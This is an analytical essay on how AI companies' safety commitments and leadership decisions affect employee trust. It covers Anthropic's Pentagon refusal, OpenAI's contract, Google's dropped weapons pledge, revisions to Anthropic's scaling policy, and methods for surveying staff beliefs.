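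Little information from inside Anthropic has become public since the refusal. Amodei wrote an internal post within hours of the government's announcements, it leaked, and he apologised for its tone. He described that Friday as "a difficult day for the company". Anthropic has published no survey comparing staff views before and after the refusal, and there has been no wave of public letters from employees for or against the decision.

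Later evidence suggests that the refusal didn't settle the question of Anthropic's priorities. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September, still thought the company put beating its competitors ahead of safety. His complaint is consistent with the refusal, because leaders can be firm about misuse and still rush to build more capable models. He objected to the speed of that race, while the refusal concerned what one customer could do with existing models.

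The refusal also wouldn't reassure an employee who dislikes military work in general. Amodei stressed how much Anthropic had done for the armed forces and offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost until the Pentagon had a replacement. The military kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. In June he told Bloomberg that he didn't know whether Claude had been used in an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but that such a use wouldn't have crossed the company's limits. Staff could reasonably conclude that Anthropic's priority in practice was to serve the military, with two exceptions it would defend at great expense.

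### OpenAI signs

Hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Many people saw a broken promise, because Sam Altman had just told his staff in a memo that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits. According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), Altman also wrote in that memo that OpenAI would look for a deal and would ask to exclude uses that were "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", such as domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons. The contract he signed is close to what he had described, though employees who remembered only the first half of the memo would still have felt misled.

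OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI enforces the limits partly through technology. It controls the filters and runs the models only in the cloud, which it says makes it impossible to build them into a weapon. Its own security-cleared staff are also involved. OpenAI argues that this protects people better than Anthropic's approach, because Anthropic had removed some safeguards from its military models and relied on usage rules.

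That may well be true, and a filter that blocks a request is harder to ignore than a clause in a contract. The contract offers weaker protection. It bars OpenAI's models from directing autonomous weapons independently only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says that naming the current rules in the contract locks them in. Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI replied that the Pentagon can change its own policies whenever it wants, though he thought the wording seemed to hold the Pentagon to existing surveillance law. He added that nobody could judge the limits without seeing the whole contract, which OpenAI says it can't publish because the system is classified.

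Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly called the extra restrictions "window dressing". He presumably didn't expect to lose his job for criticising his employer under his own name, which is to the company's credit.

Altman conceded within a day or so that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good". In a memo to staff he wrote that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Fortune (2026). He said he had hurried because he wanted to calm a fight that might end with the government coercing or even nationalising an AI company. On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording that prohibits intentional surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data, and keeps the models from intelligence agencies such as the NSA unless those agencies sign a new agreement. Purchased data had been one of the main obstacles in Anthropic's negotiations.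 The Pentagon had said a similar limit was unnecessary, but it accepted this one in writing from a company it wanted to work with.

For OpenAI employees, the signing was weaker evidence of misplaced priorities than it looks, because OpenAI had just watched the government punish a rival for refusing, and even leaders who put safety first might sign under that threat. The haste was better evidence, since the public record shows no Friday deadline for OpenAI and Altman has said he should have taken longer. The amendment then showed staff that objections could change a contract within three days, although angry customers were objecting at the same time.

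### The open letter and a resignation

Employees of Google and OpenAI had begun signing an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", before OpenAI's deal. They asked their leaders to "continue to refuse" the Pentagon's demands for permission to use the companies' models for mass domestic surveillance and for killing without human oversight. By 28 February, 573 current Google employees and 93 current OpenAI employees had signed, according to Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). The total had reached nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026), and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* puts it at almost a thousand. The later reports don't give separate figures for each company.

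OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March, so the 93 who signed were about 2% of its staff. Even if everyone who signed after 28 February worked there, the share would be under 10%. Google's 573 signatories were about 0.3% of a workforce of roughly 190,000, most of whom don't work on AI. These small percentages are hard to interpret, because signing a letter against one's employer's interests takes some courage. When about 450 people had signed, Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* noted that about half had withheld their names from the public. But in November 2023, 738 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board brought Altman back. Those employees were defending their company and the value of their shares, while the 2026 signatories had nothing to gain financially.

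The letter is some of the best evidence that a leader's costly choice can change what employees do, although these employees worked at other companies and had Amodei's refusal as an example to point to. More than 100 Google AI employees wrote to the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits, according to The Decoder. In March, Dean joined more than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI in a court brief supporting Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reports that in April hundreds of Google's AI researchers urged their chief executive to refuse all classified military work, which goes further than Anthropic ever did.

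Some of these employees would have objected anyway. Campaign groups at Amazon, Google and Microsoft that had opposed military contracts for years published their own letter the same week. In 2018, Google staff had no rival's example to follow, but their protests helped to end the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage.

Nolan reports that OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the contract after more than a year in the job. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got". Like Altman, she criticised the speed of the decision. She was one senior employee among thousands, so her resignation can't show what those who stayed believed.

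### Refusals that staff or journalists forced

Over four days in June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced limits on selling facial recognition to American police. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of its Rekognition software, which it later extended indefinitely. Microsoft said it hadn't sold the technology to US police departments and wouldn't do so until Congress passed a law regulating it.

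A police officer in Minneapolis had murdered George Floyd two weeks earlier, and protests had spread across the country. In 2018, researchers had shown that commercial systems made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Amazon employees asked Jeff Bezos that year to stop selling Rekognition to the police, but Amazon kept selling it for two more years. Its staff could learn that their objections hadn't been enough, and that their leaders would act once the public was angry. Microsoft gave up only possible future sales. IBM's refusal looks most like a choice by its leaders because IBM moved first, but its facial recognition business was reportedly small.

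In 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from an existing customer, Israel's defence ministry, after employees in a group called No Azure for Apartheid had protested for more than a year against the company's work for the Israeli military. In May Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. On 6 August the Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft opened a second review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that it had cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of the ministry. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the ministry.

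In between, protesters had occupied Smith's office, and Microsoft dismissed several employees over the protests, saying they had seriously breached company policy. Within a month, the remaining staff had therefore seen the company withdraw services from a paying customer because of how it used them, and had seen people who demanded something like this lose their jobs. Smith explained the timing by saying that Microsoft's privacy promises prevented it from looking at a customer's data, so the journalists' sources knew things the company couldn't. If he is right, the leaders acted when they learned the facts and weren't simply giving in to bad publicity.

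Even so, a newspaper article achieved in seven weeks what more than a year of internal protest had not, so the next engineer who discovers a misuse may call a journalist before she tells her manager. Leaders who refuse only after the press has found out can prevent the harm and still teach their staff that internal channels don't work. The same would happen if the invented company switched off the Spanish dose answers the day after a newspaper printed them. Patients would be safer, but the tester who had reported the failure weeks earlier would see that his report hadn't been enough to get the answers switched off.

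## What happens to trust when a company withdraws a safety commitment?

Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, and withdrew the promise in 2025. Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, and dropped that promise in February 2026. Neither company has published a survey of what its staff believed before and after the change. Public reactions and research on broken promises suggest that leaders who withdraw a promise openly keep more trust than leaders who break one quietly, but that staff then rely less on the next promise.

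### Google's weapons pledge

In March 2018 journalists revealed that Google was supplying AI to Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage programme. About 4,000 employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. Six days later Pichai published AI principles that listed four kinds of AI Google would not build, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. He said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

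Google gave up little money on the contract, which was reportedly worth at least $9 million. Leaked emails showed that sales staff hoped it would grow to $250 million a year, about 0.2% of the company's revenue. That October Google also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. But it lacked the security certifications for part of the work, so it might have lost the bid anyway.

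Staff had forced the Maven decision, so they learned more from it about their own influence than about their leaders' values. That influence then seemed to fade. In 2022 Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after protests over its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI applications it would not build. In a post setting out the new principles, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, justified the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They did not list what had been removed. Google now promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. At a staff meeting later that month, Kent Walker, Google's president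 of global affairs, reportedly said that the strict bans of 2018 did not suit the more nuanced conversations the company was now having. The president of the Alphabet Workers Union objected that Google had dropped the pledge without asking employees or the public.

Google's leaders may have sincerely changed their minds. Russia invaded Ukraine after 2018, and many people who had opposed military AI came to think democracies needed it. But for Hassabis, the change reversed a position he had once given up money to defend. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of the AI companies, as saying that they always break promises to do something safe and expensive when the time comes to keep them. Yudkowsky's only exception is Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google, which promised an ethics board. He adds that Google didn't honour its side of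 the deal.

Google employees have continued to object since the company deleted its pledge, which had lasted six years and eight months. In spring 2025 about 300 DeepMind staff in London were reportedly trying to unionise, partly because of the deletion, and in 2026 hundreds of Google employees signed letters asking for limits on military use. However, nearly 5% of about 85,000 employees signed the 2018 letter, while only about 0.3% of a much larger workforce signed the February 2026 letter. The comparison is rough, because the 2018 letter concerned a contract Google had already signed. Some of the keenest objectors had also left by 2026, and other employees may have come to agree with their leaders.

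### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to meet a stricter level before going further, and it promised to pause training or delay release if it couldn't. In May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

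The policy always had an escape clause, which grew with each major version. The table draws on the policy's current text and on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research institute GovAI.

| Version | If safeguards fall behind | What rivals' conduct changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | Anthropic may loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a catastrophe |
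| 2.0 to 2.2, from October 2024 | Pause training or delay release | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0 to 3.4, from February 2026 | Publish the risk and the reasons for going ahead | Anthropic promises to delay only if it has a clear lead or if its rivals have strong safeguards |

Version 3.0 kept the existing safeguards but moved tougher future ones, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if rivals fell short, but now starts from a lower one and promises to raise it only if rivals raise theirs or if it is clearly ahead.

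### The case for dropping it

Anthropic's main argument is about collective action. The danger from AI depends on what every developer does, so if a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. A pause that removed one percentage point of risk would still make the world more dangerous if losing a careful company at the frontier added two points, but it would be worth it if the loss added only half a point. Nobody can measure either figure well, and Anthropic has a financial interest in the answer that lets it continue. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

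Anthropic also gave practical reasons. It had expected clear test results to persuade governments and rivals to act, but its models passed most of the quick biology tests, and this was not enough to show that they were dangerous. A laboratory trial took so long that stronger models were available by the time it finished. American politics had turned against regulation, and no single company could provide the security needed at the highest levels. Anthropic says it could have made the still-undefined higher levels easy to meet, but that this would have betrayed the policy's purpose.

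Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says he always saw the policy as a first attempt that might change fundamentally, and had hoped such promises would lead to regulation, not to one company pausing alone. He accepts that people easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression. He also argues that the old rules gave the company a reason not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, because that finding could trigger a ruinous pause.

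Williams and Freund reacted badly at first. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, that other companies would weaken their own promises, and that Anthropic would still be evaluating itself. They became more favourable after studying the details, partly because the new risk reports cover models that Anthropic uses internally, and partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They conclude that it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments nobody will follow.

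### Had Anthropic promised?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, as Odysseus's crew bound him so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. In 2023 an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that he evidently hadn't read the policy. After Anthropic changed the policy, Hubinger wrote in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. Habryka replied that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

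Seán Ó héigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies risks from AI, accused Anthropic of using the promise to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety and argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to regulate. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed in a public reply that the policy had played some role in recruitment, but he thought an earlier belief that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more. He wrote that he and colleagues had made the policy sound much more ironclad than it was, which "reflected pretty poor judgement".

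That earlier belief makes the withdrawal look like part of a pattern. Anthropic's decision not to release its first Claude in 2022 fitted the idea that it would stay behind the frontier. Mowshowitz writes that people made major career decisions because of that idea, and that Anthropic then moved to the front. One person he quotes describes being told that the scaling policy was the new reason not to worry, until the company dropped the policy's central promise too. Zohar and Luria's theory would predict that a second reversal does more damage than the first.

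Thomas also revealed that an early discussion of something like version 3.0 was widely accessible inside the company in January 2025, and that many employees could see near-final drafts for at least three months before publication. Version 2.2, which still called itself a public commitment, took effect four months after that discussion. The company had not settled on the change by then, and Mowshowitz says the board approved it only shortly before the announcement. But a researcher who joined in mid-2025 because of the public policy may have learned in her first month that colleagues were drafting its replacement.

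The staff who have commented under their own names mostly support the change. Thomas calls version 3.0 an improvement but felt "something like mourning or grief" for the original. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, says the company misjudged how the political climate would develop. These comments come from a few people defending their employer, so they don't show what most staff thought. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* repeats a report that Mrinank Sharma resigned partly over the policy changes. This is possible, since drafts were already circulating when he left, 15 days before version 3.0 was published, but his public letter didn't mention the policy.

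### What research on broken promises predicts

The organisational researcher Denise Rousseau uses the term "psychological contract" for an employee's beliefs about what she and her employer owe each other. The contract is based on what the employee understood her employer to promise, even if the documents say something different. An escape clause in a footnote therefore protects a company from being accused of breaking its word only by people who knew about the clause and took it seriously.

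In a 2000 study, Sandra Robinson and Elizabeth Morrison surveyed 147 managers just before they started a new job and again 18 months later. Managers who thought their employer had broken a promise felt most betrayed when they also thought it had done so on purpose and had treated them unfairly in the process. Google and Anthropic both blamed competition when they withdrew safety commitments, which presents the decision as forced on them. Managers who had many other job options when they were hired were also more likely to report a broken promise, and AI researchers usually have many options.

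Hao Zhao and colleagues' 2007 meta-analysis of 51 studies found that employees who reported broken promises trusted their employer less, were less satisfied and thought more about leaving, but were not reliably more likely to leave. A company that withdraws a promise may therefore lose its employees' trust even if few of them leave.

Other experiments suggest that people judge leaders more harshly for abandoning a position if the leaders had justified it on moral rather than practical grounds. In 15 studies with more than 5,000 participants, published in 2017, the psychologist Tamar Kreps and colleagues found that people saw such leaders as more hypocritical, even when participants agreed with the leader's new view. Habryka similarly thinks that Anthropic was right to abandon its old policy, which he considers unworkable, but that people should still hold the company to account for having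 made the promise.

Two other studies suggest that openness helps. In 2017 Jillian Jordan and colleagues found that people dislike hypocrites mainly for pretending to be better than they are, and judge them much less harshly when they admit to the behaviour they condemn. In a 2006 experiment by Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues, players sent money to a partner who at first kept it all. Trust recovered if the partner then behaved well for several rounds, but it never fully recovered if he had also lied about what he would do, even when he apologised. The players were strangers playing for small sums, and the studies of employees mostly concerned matters such as pay and training. No one has tested whether staff react in the same way when a company withdraws a promise that protects the public.

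### Is it better to withdraw a promise than to break it?

Suppose a company has a rule that it will delay any model that gives more than 1 wrong drug dose in 100, but an executive has privately decided not to delay for 2 in 100. If she keeps the rule, a tester who measures 2 in 100 will be asked by his manager whether he chose the hardest questions, and he may learn to produce a result of 1 in 100. If she replaces the rule with a promise to publish the error rate and her reasons for launching, he can report 2 in 100 without that pressure. Karnofsky's argument about incentives applies here, and NASA's shifting criteria for certifying shuttle flights support it.

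An open withdrawal can also improve staff's opinion of a leader's honesty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an employee thinks her leaders are equally likely to be candid or not. Among leaders who have decided not to keep a promise, 80% of the candid ones and 20% of the others would announce it in advance. An announcement should then raise her belief that her leaders are candid from 50% to 80%. But if drafts had been circulating for months and would have leaked, perhaps 60% of the less candid leaders would have announced it too, and her belief should rise to only 57%.

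Anthropic was only partly open in its announcement, though more open than Google was. It explained its reasoning at length and published the old and new texts, but the announcement never used the word "pause". Karnofsky called the move away from pausing the biggest change in a personal post, which he said did not speak for the company. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told Time magazine that he didn't think Anthropic was making "any kind of U-turn".

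When a company withdraws a safety commitment, testers who could once cite it now have to argue their case. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, liked the new reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. An honest withdrawal also shows staff that their leaders would not have paused, though some had joined the company believing they would.

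On this evidence, withdrawing a promise does less harm inside a company than leaving in place one that its leaders expect to break, mainly because testers can report honestly once the promise is gone. Withdrawing a promise is still worse than making a smaller one and keeping it. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have guaranteed minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required board approval for any model above a certain capability level. Staff could check either commitment every year.

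### After the withdrawal

Two days after publishing version 3.0, Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, so staff saw their leaders give up one commitment and defend another in the same week. Mowshowitz concludes that a stand a company takes now is worth more than a promise to take one later. He also promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever made a real sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. People could reasonably disagree about whether Anthropic's summer training pause and its pretraining delay were long enough to count. Since no rule now required Anthropic to stop in most cases, these pauses are better evidence of its leaders' priorities than required pauses would have been, but they give staff less basis for predicting the next one.

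Anthropic has changed the policy four times since February. Version 3.1 clarified that the company may pause whenever it thinks it should, and Anthropic says version 3.2 allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of risk reports. By version 3.4, the policy said the company would "strongly consider" a pause even in cases the policy doesn't list.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company told investors it had met the policy's most serious threshold, which concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. The company based this on the models it expected to build, not those it already had. A day earlier it had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the one to investors concerned the company's overall rate of progress and the other concerned a single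 model.

This somewhat supports Karnofsky's argument, because Anthropic declared the threshold early once doing so no longer risked forcing a pause. But the company was also about to sell shares, and securities law gave it a strong reason to disclose. The declaration also fits Painter's fear. The policy promises a delay at this point only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, or strong evidence that its competitors are equally safe. With OpenAI so close behind, Anthropic could hardly claim such a lead.

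### Can leaders still accept losses after a share listing?

Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, and they began trading on 19 November. Its ordinary shareholders cannot outvote the people who make its safety decisions. The seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, and each has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another special share, which lets it elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If the founders want to delay a model, shareholders who want the revenue can sell their shares but cannot replace the board.

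The same structure protects founders who want to move faster. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the scaling policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, so the people who withdrew the last commitment could propose withdrawing another. The main check on them is the trust's power over the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interprets the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If so, employees who own shares could help decide whether that check remains. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

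Production pressure at Anthropic now comes more from its bills than from its shareholders' votes. The company has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, mostly for computing, which equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the same rate. Anthropic can afford a delay for now, because its cash and the money it raised in November total about $237 billion. A six-week delay that cut revenue by a tenth over that time would cost it about $0.8 billion. The pressure will grow if revenue stops rising, because Anthropic will still owe these payments.

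The leaders and their staff also have more to lose personally. Bond (2026) reports in *Critics are worried about Anthropic's influence after first day of public trading* that each founder sold about $280 million of shares and kept a stake worth about $23 billion at the first day's close. A 10% fall in the share price would reduce each founder's stake by about $2.3 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so most of that loss would fall on the causes they support. Other employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day. A tester who reports a blocking failure may now lower the value of colleagues' savings, which the old policy did not have to account for.

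The filing is a poor guide to whether the leaders would accept such losses. Lawyers write the warnings in these filings to protect the company from lawsuits, so a company would file much the same document whether or not it was sincere. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to accept losses for safety, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) notes that the company gives no assurance it will achieve its public purpose.

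On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published the same month, Amodei calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, argues for laws that would slow the whole industry, and says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. His listing-day promise has no exception for what rivals do, but the board-approved scaling policy says the company can't commit to meeting its own industry-wide standards alone. The promise also sets no threshold and names nobody to judge whether the company has kept it. An employee who remembers February has good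 reason to plan around the policy rather than the promise.

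## How can one tell whether employees believe the principles?

A company has to judge whether employees believe its principles by what they say in surveys and what they do at work. The best single measure is an anonymous survey, repeated at regular intervals, with questions that ask employees to weigh safety against speed. The company can check the answers against its records of what testers did when a model failed a test. Outsiders mostly see staff retention figures and ratings of published documents, which reveal much less about what employees believe.

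### Questions that make safety compete with speed

Nearly everyone will agree that "safety is important at this company", so the invented company could rewrite its questions to make staff say which goal takes priority. Staff would rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement that almost anyone would accept | Version in which safety competes with speed |
|---|---|
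| My manager cares about safety. | My manager would rather miss a launch date than skip a safety test. |
| We test our models thoroughly. | When a project runs late, we still run every safety test in full. |
| The company welcomes concerns. | If I reported a serious failure two days before a launch, the launch would wait. |
| Our leaders are committed to our principles. | In the past year, our leaders have given up time or money to keep our principles. |

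The chemical manufacturer that Payne and colleagues studied asked employees to rate 12 statements, most of them written by its own safety staff. Few described a trade-off between safety and another goal. The closest was that staff "always take time to stop and assess the safety hazards before doing a job", which averaged 4.2. The statement that the site took every incident seriously and investigated it had the highest average, 4.4, but its ratings hardly differed between sites, so it did little to distinguish good sites from bad ones. Employees gave lower ratings to specific things they could see for themselves, such as whether the site kept its drawings up to date (3.4) and avoided large backlogs (3.5).

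A company can also ask employees for a forecast: "If a model fails a safety test two weeks before launch, what is the chance that we delay it?" An employee's answer is a better guide to whether she will object than her opinion of her leaders' sincerity. The company can then compare the forecasts with its record. If staff put the chance at 30% on average but leaders delayed 6 of the last 10 such launches, most staff probably never heard about the delays.

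Staff may not answer a survey honestly. As with an anonymous hotline, a tester in a small team may worry that his manager will recognise him, and an employee who owns shares may not want bad results to leak. Others won't answer at all. The chemical company invited roughly 16,000 employees, and about half took part. If the half who reply average 4.0 and the rest would have averaged 3.0, the true average is 3.5.

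The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, sets a benchmark for staff surveys that at least 70% of staff should agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear". In a company with 1,000 employees, all 50 testers could disagree and the result could still be 95%. Companies should therefore report testers' answers separately, as long as the group is large enough to keep them anonymous.

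### Why agreement matters as well as the average

Suppose two teams of 40 people at the invented company rate the statement that a launch would wait for a serious failure.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the first team | 0 | 2 | 19 | 16 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| People in the second team | 0 | 13 | 8 | 5 | 14 | 3.5 | 1.6 |

Two teams can both average 3.5 on trust in the company when the first shares a lukewarm view and the second has nearly equal numbers who trust the company and who don't. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is higher for the second team.

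In 1984 the psychologist Lawrence James and colleagues proposed an index that compares a group's variance with the variance of random answers. If people picked each of the five answers equally often, the mean would be 3 and the variance would be the average of 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which is 2. The index is 1 minus the ratio of the observed variance to this random variance, so it is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75 for the first team and 1 − 1.6/2 = 0.2 for the second. By convention, researchers often require an index of about 0.7 before they treat a team's average as a shared view.

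The company should ask why the second team is split. The two groups may have different managers, or one may have watched an executive overrule a tester. On Zohar and Luria's account, such a split suggests that leaders have acted inconsistently.

The index depends on what random answers are assumed to look like, and people rarely use the bottom of the scale. At the chemical company, seven of the 12 statements averaged 4.0 or more. If people with no common view chose 3, 4 or 5 in equal numbers, the variance of random answers would be 0.67, and the first team's index would fall from 0.75 to 0.25. Fear can also produce a high index, because a team agrees perfectly if everyone cautiously answers 5.

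### Before and after a delayed launch

A single survey can't show whether a leader's decision changed anyone's mind. Suppose a company surveys all its teams every quarter and then delays one team's launch over a failed safety test. That team's average score rises from 3.2 to 3.8, while the average for the other teams rises from 3.3 to 3.5. The other teams gained 0.2 without a delay, so the delay seems to account for 0.4 of the first team's 0.6 gain.

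This subtraction gives the right answer only if several assumptions hold. The most important is that the first team would also have gained 0.2 if its launch had gone ahead. It might have gained more, because a team that scores badly in one quarter often recovers in the next. The assumption would be more believable if earlier surveys showed the teams' scores rising and falling together for two years.

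The delay must also not have affected the other teams, so its effect is harder to measure when everyone hears about it. If the executive explained her decision to the whole company, her explanation may have caused some or all of the other teams' gain of 0.2, and the true effect could be as large as 0.6.

A comparison of two surveys is also misleading if different people answer each one. Suppose a team of ten averages 3.2, and two members who answered 1 resign before the second survey. The remaining eight then average 3.75, although nobody has changed their mind. The company can avoid this by comparing only the people who answered both surveys, but it needs a way to match their answers without identifying them. An outside firm could keep the key that links each person's two sets of answers.

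Finally, nothing else that could affect the first team's answers should have happened in the same months. A delay usually brings other changes, such as extra testers or six weeks of normal working hours, and rested people may rate their manager higher. The company could survey the team again as its next deadline approaches, when the pressure is back.

Some or all of the 0.4 could also be due to chance. If 40 different people answered in each group each time, and their answers typically varied by about a point, the margin of error would be about 0.6 in either direction, so the delay might have had no effect. With 400 people in each group, the margin would shrink to 0.2. More respondents wouldn't help with the other assumptions, though, because there would still be only one delayed launch. Zohar and Polachek dealt with most of these problems by choosing at random which supervisors received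 feedback, but a company is unlikely to delay launches at random.

### What staff do

Behaviour is harder to fake than a survey answer, and companies already record much of it. But the simplest counts of it are ambiguous.

| What a company could count | Why the count can mislead | A more revealing figure |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns that staff raise | There may be more problems | Share of failed tests that testers reported as blocking |
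| Concerns that managers resolve | Managers may close cases without fixing anything | Days between a report and a successful retest |
| Launches that leaders stop | Careful teams may catch problems early and need fewer stops | Share of launches that went ahead despite a failed test |
| Reports to a hotline | Staff may be avoiding their own managers | Share of reporters who give their names |
| Resignations | Rivals may pay more | Difference between safety staff and other engineers on similar pay |

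Suppose testers noticed 100 problems last year and reported 20 of them, then noticed 50 this year and reported 20. The number of reports hasn't changed, but the share of problems reported has doubled, from 20% to 40%. The company can't count problems that nobody wrote down, but its testing software records every result over the limit. It can check how many of those results reached the executive as blocking problems and how many as "slightly above target".

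A hotline that receives few reports is just as hard to interpret. Staff may have nothing to report, or they may never have heard of the hotline, like most of the hourly workers interviewed at BP's refineries. A growing share of signed reports is better evidence of trust, since people who give their names are relying on the company not to punish them.

Few AI companies seem to measure any of this. The Future of Life Institute checked whether nine of them track the outcomes of reports, how long investigations take, how many reports are anonymous and whether people who make reports face retaliation, and all nine scored zero. None scored points for monitoring for retaliation in the year after an investigation either. The scores depend on what the companies disclosed, so some may keep such figures privately.

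### Why retention is a poor measure of trust

Commentators often treat retention as a measure of culture because they expect employees who stop believing in a company to leave. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reports an analysis by the venture capital firm SignalFire of employees hired in the previous two years. Anthropic had kept 80% of its hires, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way.

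These figures fit the idea that Anthropic's staff trusted its leaders more, but pay and growth could also explain them. Anthropic was younger and its products were becoming popular with programmers, so an engineer could expect her shares to gain value if she stayed. DeepMind reportedly barred some researchers by contract from joining a rival for six to 12 months, which may have kept people who would otherwise have left. At OpenAI, some top researchers could earn more than $10 million a year, and the company paid large bonuses to stop people from joining a start-up.

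Growth can distort the comparison even if pay is equal, because a fast-growing company has more new recruits, who have had less time to leave. Suppose 2% of recruits leave two companies every month. If one company's recruits all joined 11 months ago and the other's all joined 20 months ago, 80% will remain at the first and 67% at the second. Those percentages match the retention figures for Anthropic and OpenAI, even though staff in this example are equally loyal at both companies. Nolan's report doesn't give the lengths of service needed to rule this out.

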